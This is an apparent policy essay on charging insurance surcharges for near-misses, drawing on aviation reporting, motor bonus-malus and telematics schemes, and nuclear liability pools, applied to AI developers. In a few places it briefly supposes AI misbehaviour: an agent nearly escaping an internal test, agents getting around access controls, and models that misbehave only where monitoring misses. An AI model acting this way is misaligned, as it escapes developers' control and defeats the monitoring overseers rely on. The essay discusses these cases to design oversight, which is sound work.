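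Later work found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near-miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used situations such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People became complacent when they saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a homeowner whose house survived the last hurricane may stay for the next one, but is more likely to leave if a falling tree narrowly missed the bedroom.

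A premium based only on losses reinforces the complacent reading of near-misses. In a bonus-malus system, a year with ten lucky escapes counts as claim-free and earns the customer a discount. Charging for near-misses would correct this, because the company's managers would learn from the higher premium that the escape was bad news. The charge could be far below the $2 billion in the first section's example and still have this effect, though presumably it has to be large enough for someone senior to ask about it.

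On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then looked at earlier encounters between helicopters and airliners there. According to WFDD, a public radio station, the NTSB initially counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of those events, or about one for every 11,100 operations, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

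These near-misses, unlike trips on stairs, are nearly the same event as the disaster. Chance often accounts for the difference between an encounter at 500 feet and a collision. Moving a helicopter route away from a runway's approach path makes both less likely, so p′/λ′ should be well above zero. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), presented to Congress by the board's chair, describes a second analysis, in which the NTSB found 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. The encounters clustered in several places, including the accident site. Nobody had collided at the other clusters, north and south of the airport, so a map of the encounters would have shown which places to examine, but not which one would have the accident.

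Nobody acted on the pattern in time. Homendy told reporters that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, could have used the data at any time. FlightGlobal quotes her as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the failure to evaluate available data as part of the probable cause.

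Homendy's account of the control tower resembles the experiments. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep their own distance by sight, and this had worked so often that a controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing. The tower's automatic conflict alarm had also become much less effective as a warning. It could be heard behind 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half hour before the collision, and in research that Homendy cites, 81–87% of alerts were nuisance alerts. A surcharge on every alarm would therefore fall mostly on nuisance alerts, and it would give whoever pays it a reason to make the alarm less sensitive.

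### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Most near-misses in aviation leave no collision to investigate and no clear radar trace, so somebody has to report them. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United shared the story only within the company. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

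The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised its role as an enforcer would discourage people from trusting the programme. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else can report unsafe events or hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

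The reward is a partial amnesty. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it imposes no fine and no suspension of their licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
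- the person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report, returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, and keeps no copy of that part. The FAA may not use a report for enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act on the same violation if it learns of it some other way, which is why the amnesty is worth having. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude doesn't know whether a controller noticed, and filing a report is an easy way to get protection in case one did. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

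NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 106,087 reports for 2023, about 8,800 a month, up from roughly 400 a month in the early days. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, estimates about 126,000 a year, of which airlines forward 85% from their own reporting systems. Fewer than a fifth of reports enter the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

Reports like these are good for finding hazards that nobody was looking for. In 2023, NASA relayed a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The markings met the standard, but the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a warning cross and move it closer to the runway. NASA had sent more than 7,400 such alerts by the end of that year, though it cannot require anyone to act on them.

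Reports are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. They rose by 18% between 2014 and 2023, which could mean more danger, more flying or more willingness to report. They fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so that drop doesn't show that flying became safer. Reporting is also voluntary, and a pilot who may have been caught has more reason to file than one whose mistake left no trace. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article for the industry, therefore advises caution with statistics based only on how common a kind of report is.

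A survey of randomly chosen pilots avoids self-selection if most of them answer. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), which reviewed NASA's attempt at such a survey, explains that random selection gives a basis for estimating rates and their margin of error. An auditor could similarly draw a random sample of activity logs from an AI developer's agents, instead of waiting for the developer to volunteer the worst ones.

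### Charging for what aviation forgives

Aviation gets reports of near-misses by promising not to punish the people who report them, whereas experience rating would charge developers for the near-misses they report. NASA expects "a significant loss of safety data" if reporters lose their protection. This is the opinion of the agency that runs the reporting system, but it is consistent with how employers handle small injury claims.

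The size of the problem depends on how likely the insurer is to find out anyway. Suppose a developer pays a surcharge s for a near-miss it reports. If it hides the near-miss, the insurer still discovers it with probability q, and the developer then pays s plus a penalty f. Hiding costs q(s + f) on average, so the developer gains from reporting only if

f > s(1 − q)/q.

If a concealed near-miss has a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for concealing it must be more than nine times the surcharge. That is $2.7 billion for the first section's $300 million surcharge and $18 billion for the $2 billion surcharge, which many developers could not pay. If the chance of discovery is 90%, a penalty of about $222 million is enough for the $2 billion surcharge. Detecting more near-misses can therefore substitute for larger penalties, and is probably more practical.

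The insurer's other option is to discount the surcharge for near-misses that developers report. If there is no penalty for hiding, a developer will report a near-miss as long as doing so costs it less than qs, the average amount it would expect to pay if it hid the event. At a 10% chance of discovery, the insurer could charge a little under 10% of the full surcharge for reported near-misses and all of it for hidden ones that are discovered. This loses almost no deterrence, because the insurer could not have collected more than qs on average from a developer that was free to hide the event. NCCI's discount for minor medical claims works on the same principle, and the FAA's amnesty goes further by reducing the charge to zero.

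Insurers could not use aviation's near-miss reports to set premiums, because NASA deletes the identity of the people and companies involved, and an insurer has to know whose near-miss it was. The FAA's arrangement for companies is a closer model. The FAA forgoes civil penalties when an airline or manufacturer detects its own violation, promptly discloses it to the agency and fixes the cause, so the regulator learns the company's name.

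Such a bargain still depends on q. Controllers and other crews can see an aircraft that strays off course, so an airline has some reason to think the FAA will hear about it. When an AI agent nearly escapes from an internal test, the only trace may be in the developer's own logs.

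## Motor insurance: claims records and traffic offences

When a driver has a small accident, often nobody else is likely to tell the insurer. Much the same is true when an AI developer has a near-miss in an internal test. Motor insurers and governments have tried charges based on claims, some of which a driver can choose not to make, and charges based on traffic offences, which the police record whether or not anyone got hurt.

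### The French bonus-malus scale

All French motor insurers must use the same bonus-malus scale. An insurer can set its own reference premium for a given car, area and type of use, but must then multiply it by the driver's coefficient, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. *Article Annexe à l'article A121-1 of the French Insurance Code*, translated into English by French Business Law, sets a new driver's coefficient at 1. It lowers the coefficient by 5% for each claim-free year and raises it by 25% for each at-fault claim, with a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 3.50. Drivers keep their coefficient when they change insurers.

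Suppose a driver with a coefficient of 0.76 and a reference premium of €1,000 has one at-fault claim and no others afterwards. Insurers round the coefficient down to two decimal places, which gives these premiums:

| Renewal | Coefficient without the claim | Coefficient with the claim | Extra premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.95 | €230 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.90 | €220 |
| Third | 0.64 | 0.85 | €210 |
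| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.80 | €200 |
| Fifth | 0.57 | 0.76 | €190 |

The claim costs the driver €1,050 over five years. The two coefficients are not equal again until the thirteenth renewal, when both are at the floor, so the full surcharge is about €1,760.

A driver who looks five years ahead would rather pay for €900 of damage than claim for it. Actuaries call this the hunger for bonus, and an employer may pay for a small injury itself for a similar reason. But a driver who plans to give up driving after the next renewal loses only €230 by claiming, and so would claim.

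The 25% increase is the same whatever the claim costs, so a dented bumper and a crash that leaves someone paralysed bring the same surcharge. But a driver who is only partly to blame gets half the increase, and one who could not have avoided the accident gets none. French insurers can also add surcharges for aggravating circumstances such as drink-driving or leaving the scene of an accident, up to a combined 400% of the reference premium, according to French Business Law.

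The drivers with the best records are penalized least for a claim. After three years at 0.50, a driver's next at-fault claim does not raise the coefficient. Many drivers reach that level because claim-free years are common. In another reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government counted about eleven bonuses of 5% for every malus of 25%, and calculated that the malus would have to be about 55% to balance them. It kept the malus at 25% anyway, partly because French drivers were attached to the system.

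### Why repeated contracts can restore care

Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, explain how discounts for a good record could make people careful even if the insurer never sees how much care they take. In their model, an owner can fully insure an asset every year. If the insurance lasted only one year, the owner would take no care, like Shavell's fully insured injurer. Over many years, the insurer can compare the owner's average claim with the average it would expect from a careful owner. It charges a low premium if the owner's average is no higher than the expected average plus a margin for bad luck. Otherwise it charges a premium so high that the owner would be better off without insurance.

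The margin has to shrink as the record gets longer. If there were no margin, bad luck would keep pushing even a careful owner into the high premium. If the margin stayed the same for ever, the owner could be a little careless every year and never pay for it. Rubinstein and Yaari's solution is a margin in year t slightly above

√(2σ² · ln ln t / t),

where σ² is the variance of one year's damage when the owner takes proper care. This shrinks slowly enough that a careful owner pays the high premium only a finite number of times. It still shrinks to nothing, so carelessness doesn't pay in the long run.

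The long run can be very long if claims are rare. Suppose every claim costs the same, a careful driver has a 5% chance of a claim each year, and a careless driver has a 10% chance. For about fifty years, the margin is wider than the difference between the two drivers' expected claims, so a careless driver with average luck would keep the low premium for most of a lifetime.

The proof also makes strong assumptions about the owner and the insurer. It assumes that the contracts continue forever and that the owner cares only about the long-run average, so a high premium in thirty years matters as much as one next year. It also assumes that the owner claims for all damage and can't switch insurers, and that the insurer always follows the rule it announced. French law partly addresses switching by having the coefficient follow the driver to a new insurer, but it can't make drivers patient or stop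 them from hiding damage.

The model also assumes that the asset returns to its full value at the start of each year, which rules out extinction-scale losses because no accident ever ends the relationship. Even for smaller incidents, an AI developer that expects the race to be over soon is much less patient than the customer in the model.

### Better drivers or better driving

It is hard to tell whether these scales make anyone drive better. Drivers with past claims tend to have more claims later because many of them are worse drivers, and would even if the surcharge made each of them somewhat more careful. Researchers therefore look for changes in each driver's behaviour. For the driver in the table, a second claim in the following year would bring a surcharge of about €2,250, compared with €1,760 for the first, because the 25% increase applies to a higher coefficient. A driver who responds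 to the money should be more careful after the first claim than before it. Economists call this response moral hazard too, because insured drivers are adjusting their care to what an accident would cost them.

Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, found no evidence in French data that drivers become more careful after a claim. Such tests use the timing of claims among drivers who had exactly two in a year. If their driving never changed, the wait for the first claim and the wait between the two claims should be equally likely to be the longer one, however good or bad each driver is. If the first claim made them more careful, the second wait should usually be longer.

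This method needs a lot of data, because few drivers have two claims in a year. The at-fault claim rate in the French sample was 6.4% a year, so only about one driver in 500 would have two claims in the same year if claims were independent. A modest improvement in driving could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) uses 123,169 contracts from a Dutch insurer whose scale had twenty classes. A driver in class 8 paid 45% of the base premium after a claim-free year, but 80% after one claim. For drivers near the bottom of the scale, a second claim in the same year cost little or nothing extra, because they could hardly fall further. For drivers near the top, it cost more than the first. Drivers who respond to money should therefore become more careful after a first claim if they are near the top and less careful if they are near the bottom.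 If a crash affected drivers only by frightening them, both groups would become more careful.

Abbring and Zavadil's team calculated what another claim would cost each driver on each day of the contract. Drivers claimed less often when a claim would cost them more, and the result was statistically strong. Simpler tests based only on timing were mostly inconclusive. In the first full contract year, only 278 contracts had two or more at-fault claims.

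Experience rating can reduce claims without reducing accidents. Robinson and Zheng (2010), in *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts*, point out that it gives drivers a reason to hide accidents as well as to avoid them. Dutch drivers could avoid a higher premium by withdrawing a claim within six months, and they withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, or about 7%. Withdrawals were most common in the middle premium classes, where a first claim cost the most. In the higher classes, second claims also tended to be larger than first claims, as one would expect if drivers had stopped claiming for small damage. So at least part of the Dutch effect was a change in claiming, and the insurer's records can't show how much of the rest was better driving.

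A survey can avoid this problem by asking drivers about accidents they never reported. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour, 2010) used a postal survey of French drivers from 1995 to 1997. The drivers had reported roughly 68% of their accidents to their insurers. But the survey did not record who was at fault, and it relied on drivers' memory and honesty.

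Drivers may also become more careful after an accident because they learned from it, not because of the premium. The researchers used drivers' choices of cover to separate learning from the response to premiums, since people who learn that they drive badly have a reason to buy more insurance. They found that drivers with less than 15 years' experience responded to the financial incentive. For those with less than five years' experience, the results suggested a mixture of this response and learning. They found neither effect among drivers with more than 15 years' experience. A likely reason is that most long-standing drivers were already at or near a coefficient of 0.50, where a claim costs them little or nothing.

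These findings conflict less than they seem to. The French timing test had little power to detect a small effect and included many drivers with almost nothing at stake. The Dutch scale was much steeper. One claim raised the next premium of a class 8 driver by 78%, compared with 32% for the French driver in the table. But the Dutch study counted claims, which drivers can choose not to file. The survey is the best evidence of the three that surcharges change driving itself, and it found an effect only among less experienced drivers.

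Evidence from Israel suggests that the cost of an accident affects driving. Employers there often provide car insurance as a benefit, so many drivers don't choose their own cover. Weisburd (2012) used this to compare drivers who faced different accident costs for reasons unrelated to their own choices. A $100 reduction in the cost of an accident raised the probability of having one by 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small sum, but the data came from an insurer, so part of it may reflect drivers reporting accidents that others would not have reported.

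### Quebec's charge for offences

All the schemes above start charging only after an accident, but Quebec began charging for traffic offences too. Drivers there receive demerit points for these offences and lose their licence if they collect too many. In 1992, the province's public insurer for road injuries, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec, tied premiums to the points as well. A driver caught speeding could then pay more for insurance even if nobody had been hurt.

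*Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues, 2011) compares this charge with fines and the threat of losing a licence. A fixed fine costs a driver the same whatever their record, while the threat of suspension grows as points accumulate, because the next offence might lead to suspension. In the Quebec data, drivers did become more careful as they accumulated points. The new premiums also reduced the frequency of traffic violations, by an estimated 15%.

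Drivers could have achieved some of that reduction by avoiding the police, for instance by slowing down only where they expected a patrol. But Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile (1992)*, found that the new premiums reduced accidents as well as offences, which avoiding patrols would not have done. The change applied across the province, so something else that happened in Quebec in the early 1990s could account for part of the improvement. Still, this is better evidence on p′/λ′, the ratio of averted catastrophe risk to averted charged events, than the refinery or aviation data, because the insurer charged for offences and accidents, which are more harmful, also fell.

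The formula from the first section, s = H · p′/λ′, also shows why surcharges for traffic offences work well for drivers. Suppose that keeping to the speed limit would lower a driver's yearly chance of causing a $1 million injury by a tenth of a percentage point and would prevent one speeding ticket every two years. The extra care is worth $1,000 a year to the potential victims, so the surcharge should be $2,000 per ticket. Most drivers can pay $2,000, though few could pay $1 million, so the surcharge gives even drivers who would be judgment-proof after a serious crash a reason to take care.

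The police miss most speeding, but a larger surcharge can make up for that. If they caught half as many speeding drivers, the surcharge would have to double to $4,000 per ticket, which many drivers could still pay. Halving the detection rate would raise the surcharge for the developer in the first section from $2 billion to $4 billion.

Quebec's licence suspensions can deter people who can't pay. Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet (2012) distinguish monetary incentives, such as fines and premiums, from non-monetary ones. The 2011 study used drivers' response to the premiums to put a money value on the threat of suspension. For example, if the threat reduced offences among drivers close to losing their licence by as much as a $500 surcharge would have, its value would be about $500. A regulator could similarly threaten to suspend a developer's permission to run its most capable models, which could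 deter a company that couldn't pay a surcharge but still wanted to operate.

### Charging for every trip

The police see most drivers for a few minutes a year at most, but a telematics insurer uses a phone app or a device in the car to record how customers drive, and adjusts their premiums accordingly. The Canadian insurer Desjardins has run such a programme since 2013. Its app scores speed, quick acceleration, hard braking, phone use, distance, time of day and destinations, according to ICMIF's *Desjardins Insurance* (2021).

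Some of these measures track how carefully people drive, and others track how much they drive. Both matter, since even a careless driver who drives only 500 kilometres a year probably won't hit many people. Accident-based premiums reflect both to some extent, but an app lets the insurer charge for them separately. An insurer of AI developers might want to know both how many hours a developer's agents run and how often they try to break the rules per hour.

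Canadian Underwriter's *New Intact Insurance, belairdirect offering in Quebec links driving behaviour* describes discounts of up to 25%. The full discount would save the French driver in the earlier example €190 a year. Many customers seem willing to be monitored. In Insurance Portal's *Pricing good driving*, a manager at the insurer Wawanesa says that half of its new motor customers in Ontario have its programme and that 12% of new customers in Quebec have applied for the version it launched there later.

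We can't tell from uptake whether the apps prevent crashes. Careful drivers have the most to gain from joining, so a low crash rate among participants might only mean that good drivers signed up. An insurer could find out by installing the app for a random group of customers and offering the discount to only half of them. Until someone runs a large enough trial and counts the crashes, the case for telematics rests mostly on the Quebec evidence that drivers respond to charges for their conduct.

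### What makes an offence chargeable

Speeding and hard braking, like a refinery's Tier 3 events, happen often enough for an insurer to distinguish riskier customers from safer ones quickly. Their frequency also lets the insurer charge for the conduct sooner. A driver who gets a worse score the same evening is more likely to change a habit than one who pays more at the next renewal for a mistake made ten months earlier.

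The record also doesn't depend on the driver's willingness to report, because a police officer writes the ticket or a device logs the trip. This is a big advantage over claims, which French drivers withhold and Dutch drivers withdraw. Drivers can still interfere with the logging, for instance by leaving the phone at home, but the insurer can compare the recorded distance with the car's odometer. An insurer of AI developers would need a similar check that a developer's own logs were complete.

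The hardest condition to meet is a known link to the harm. Motor insurers can compare offences and driving scores with large numbers of crashes. If hard braking didn't help predict crashes once they accounted for speed, they could stop charging for it. An insurer of AI developers could run similar tests on ordinary incidents, for example by checking whether developers whose agents often try to get around access controls later have more costly break-ins. The insurer would still have to rely on argument to link break-ins to extinction.

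A measure that predicts crashes may stop predicting them once premiums depend on it. A driver who learns to brake gently to get a lower premium might brake too late when a child runs into the road. An AI developer could go further than the filters in the first section and train its models not to trigger whatever the insurer counts, but the models might only learn to misbehave in ways that the monitoring misses.

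## Nuclear power: inspections, retrospective premiums and accident precursors

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for charging AI developers for catastrophic risk, because few companies run reactors, an accident could cost more than any of them could pay, and a public backstop of some kind has existed from the start. Nuclear insurers also have far fewer accidents to learn from than motor insurers, who have thousands. The United States has had only one serious accident at a large commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

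The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry can owe the public after an accident and requires it to have the money ready. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) gives the current sums. Each site carries $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. The two layers total a little over $16 billion. If the costs exceed that total, Congress decides whether to provide more.

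Operators have faced four kinds of charge under this system, and each rewards something different.

| Charge | Amount | What lowers it for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for private liability cover | About $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor | A small reactor, a remote site, a good operating record |
| Industry Credit Rating Plan | Refund of up to about 75% of the premium, ten years later | Low claims across the whole industry |
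| Price-Anderson retrospective premium | Up to about $158 million per reactor after an accident, plus 5% | No large accident at any reactor in the scheme |
| Federal indemnity fee, which large operating reactors no longer pay | $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity | A smaller reactor |

Operators paid the indemnity fee in return for a government promise to cover losses above their private insurance. A reactor with a thermal capacity of 3,000 megawatts owed $90,000 a year, however well or badly its owner ran it. Trout points out that a fee based on power output could encourage care only in choosing a reactor's size at the design stage.

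### What a good inspection is worth

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of nuclear liability cover in the United States. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC to send to Congress, ANI sets premiums by considering a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. The operating history includes radioactive releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events. The industry has too few losses for ordinary statistics, so underwriters rely mainly on judgment.

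ANI's Engineering Rating Factor gives each reactor a credit or a charge based on how its operating history compares with those of all the other reactors ANI insures. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that ANI's engineers also visit the plants to collect information for rating and to recommend improvements. Like Quebec's charge for traffic offences, the factor depends on conduct and minor events, so a plant can pay more without having caused any damage.

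The sums are small, though. If the factor can raise or lower the $1.1 million premium by 20%, the adjustment is at most $220,000 a year. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $40,000 an hour, so the adjustment equals five and a half hours of output, and the entire premium equals little more than a day's. Lost sales give an operator a much stronger reason than the adjustment does to avoid faults that stop the plant for a week. Arceneaux and colleagues also say that a reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator can hardly change either after building it.

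ANI has no competitors, so it avoids one of the obstacles that workers' compensation insurers face: an operator can't leave for a cheaper rival. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) includes this in its case for a similar pool for AI. A sole insurer can share its inspection reports and safety advice without the risk that competitors will copy them or that customers will leave. It can also press for stricter regulation without paying for a benefit that rivals would share.

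But even a sole insurer has little reason to charge for losses it will not pay. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm, ANI would owe $500 million, so a premium that matched ANI's risk would reflect only 0.5% of the harm. For an extinction-scale loss, with H at $10 trillion, the same cover would be 0.005% of the harm. More careful inspections would make the premium more accurate but would not raise these percentages.

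Trout suggests that a liability cap far above about $200 billion would mostly reduce AI developers' activity without making them much more careful. That may be right for a company that already expects to lose everything in an accident. But the argument gives little support to a cap of $16 billion, and when the risk is extinction, reducing the dangerous activity may be what a charge should achieve.

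### Refunds that depend on the whole industry

Under its Industry Credit Rating Plan, ANI puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve and, ten years later, refunds as much of it as past claims allow. For 2008, operators and other customers paid $57.6 million into the reserve, and in 2018 they got back $53.2 million, or 92%. For 1989, they got back only 21.5%. For 1957 to 2008 as a whole, refunds came to about 62% of the reserve premiums.

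The plan resembles the retrospective rating used in workers' compensation, except that the refund depends on the industry's claims rather than the customer's own. In 2019, the average premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000. About $740,000 of that went into the reserve, which was less than 1% of the industry's reserve premiums for the year. If the site caused a $10 million claim and ANI took all of it from one year's reserve, the site's refund would fall by about $86,000. At 7% interest, losing $86,000 in ten years is equivalent to losing about $44,000 today.

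The claims are also poor evidence about reactor safety. Three Mile Island is the only significant accident behind any of them. Most of the other claims came from workers or neighbours who blamed an injury or a loss on radiation, often from releases within the legal limits. Lawsuits multiplied after 1979, when the accident and a large jury award against the nuclear fuel company Kerr-McGee drew lawyers' attention to radiation. Part of the rise and fall in refunds therefore reflects litigation, including perhaps the long dispute over Three Mile Island, which ended only in 2003. If an insurer charged each plant for its own claims, premiums could depend on how many lawyers work nearby rather than on how safe the plant is.

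ANI has too few claims to use them to tell a dangerous plant from a safe one. At the end of November 2020, it held $3.6 million for outstanding claims and the cost of handling them, and about $726 million for future refunds, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination* (2022). The refund reserve made up 94% of its liabilities. Such a large reserve is sensible, because some injuries take decades to appear and one accident could exhaust it.

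### Paying for someone else's accident

The Price-Anderson retrospective premium is much larger than the other charges. Unlike an employer under a retrospective plan, a reactor owner pays after an accident at any owner's reactor, and the owner of the reactor that failed pays no more per reactor than the other owners.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion comes to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. Now suppose that better maintenance at one reactor would lower the yearly chance of such an accident by one in 100,000. That would spare the public an expected $100,000 a year. The savings go to different parties:

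| Who saves | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| The reactor's owner | $1,000 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $94,000 |
| ANI | $5,000 |

The owner of a single reactor gets 1% of the benefit, so the retrospective premium gives it almost no reason to pay for the maintenance. A company with twenty reactors would have more reason, because it would save $20,000. The full premium would also have taken nearly seven years to collect in 2020, when the maximum was about $138 million per reactor and an owner could owe at most about $20.5 million a year for one accident.

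The owners as a group have a strong incentive to prevent accidents because they bear nearly the whole cost up to the cap. Each therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar arrangement for AI would make every large developer pay when one of them caused a disaster short of extinction, and might lead them to inspect each other.

### How operators police each other

Reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, regularly visit each plant and grade how well it is run. INPO shares the grades with the industry's leaders but not with the public. Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes chief executives learning in front of their peers how their plants compare. An executive may care more about that comparison than about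 an insurance premium equal to a day's electricity sales.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to the plants themselves and also relies on INPO. The NRC requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL sells it to them. Trout notes that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. NEIL has also used INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade could raise a plant's premium as well as damage its reputation. Because the grades are confidential, outsiders can't easily work out by how much premiums change.

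NEIL's members have a stake in each other's plants too. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that NEIL can charge members an extra ten times their annual premium if its funds run short, though it never has. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so they are much more likely to be able to pay.

NEIL charges more for worse plants, but its engineers also visit plants, using a loss-control manual that a committee of members' engineers approves. According to slides by McArdle (2020), the aim is for every insured plant to present about the same risk to NEIL. If NEIL achieved this, it wouldn't need to charge different prices for risk. A plant that fell short would have to improve, even if it would rather pay a higher premium.

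Insisting on repairs has an advantage for catastrophes, because the insurer only has to know that a repair is needed, not how much to charge for the danger. NEIL can insist partly because of the NRC's rule, under which an operator that lost its cover and could find no other would be breaking the conditions of its licence.

When grades affect premiums, staff also have less reason to be frank with INPO's inspectors. NASA avoids this problem with pilots by promising them confidentiality. A small premium adjustment probably makes staff only slightly less frank, but a surcharge large enough to deter a catastrophe could make them much less so.

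### Whether the charges made plants safer

Arceneaux and colleagues report falling ten-year trends in most of the NRC's data on events that could have led to serious accidents. They conclude that safety at American plants is high and still improving. The improvement may well be real, but it doesn't show that premiums helped. It could also have come from the NRC's tighter rules, from INPO's inspections, or from every operator having seen Three Mile Island's owner lose a nearly new reactor. The report, which was written for the NRC, also credits the NRC's oversight.

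To measure the effect of the premiums, a researcher would need plants that faced different charges for reasons unrelated to their safety. ANI insured operating reactors at only 58 sites in 2019, and it charges more for the plants it thinks are worse. Comparing charges with accidents would have the same problem as comparing drivers' premiums with crashes, but with far less data. None of the work on nuclear insurance discussed here isolates the effect of ANI's rating factor or NEIL's premiums, and any direct effect was probably small because the sums are so small.

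The case for peer pressure is stronger. Trout says that commentators have found INPO very effective, and cites Rees's account of a utility that INPO had warned for years about one of its plants. When the warnings went unheeded, INPO took the exceptional step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result.

The plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC had already ordered it to shut down in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's warnings had failed for years to fix the plant, and the executives left only after the regulator had closed it. Peer pressure probably works best when the peers can point to a worse consequence for ignoring them. INPO's success is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary club of AI developers would work without a regulator behind it.

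### How the NRC measures a near-miss

Since 1979, the NRC has also studied near-misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Although the programme was not designed to set premiums, it estimates how close each event came to disaster, which none of the schemes in the earlier sections does. The estimate is the probability of core damage, meaning that the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down.

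An analysis has five steps:

1. NRC staff go through the reports that operators must file after certain events, along with the findings of NRC inspectors, and pick out those that might matter.
2. They work out what failed, what kept working and how long any fault lasted.
3. They enter the event into a computer model of that particular plant. The model has a branch for each safety system that could work or fail, and a probability for each branch. The analysts mark the equipment that failed as certain to fail and mostly leave the rest at its usual failure rate.
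4. The model adds up the probabilities of all the remaining paths to core damage.
5. If the result is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor. If it is at least one in a thousand, the NRC calls it a significant precursor.

In a much simplified example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and the plant needs power to keep its fuel cool. One of its two emergency diesel generators is under repair, and the other has a 3% chance of failing. If it fails, there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power in time. The probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, or three in a thousand, so the storm is a significant precursor even if the available generator starts at once.

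If both generators had been available and failed independently, the probability would have been 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or about one in 11,000. The repair made the same storm 33 times more dangerous. A simple count would treat the two cases as equal, and aviation's near-miss reports have no comparable number.

The NRC can also analyse a fault when no storm arrives. Suppose the generator is out of service for a tenth of a year, and the plant loses its grid connection once every 25 years on average. The chance of losing the grid during the repair is about 0.4%. Multiplying this by the difference between the two probabilities above gives an increase in risk of about 12 in a million. The fault is a precursor even though the plant never lost its grid connection during the repair.

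### From a probability to a price

An insurer or regulator could turn this probability into a surcharge by multiplying it by the cost of an accident. If c is the probability of core damage after an event, and H is the cost of the accident, the surcharge would be

s = cH.

The first section's formula, s = H · p′/λ′, requires an estimate of how much extra care reduces the chance of a catastrophe for each incident it prevents. The precursor method does not. Suppose events that could start an accident occur at a rate of λ a year, and every accident begins with one of them. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then p = λc, where c is now the average chance that an event leads to a catastrophe. An operator that pays cH for each event expects to pay λcH a year, which equals pH. It therefore minimises x + pH, which is also the sum that society is best served by minimising.

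The charge also deals with the cheap filter from the first section, which prevents incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. If the filter blocks only harmless events, their c is zero and the operator saves nothing by preventing them. If the operator installs a third generator, the number of storms stays the same, but c falls and so does the bill. The charge therefore rewards operators for preventing dangerous events and for making the remaining events less dangerous.

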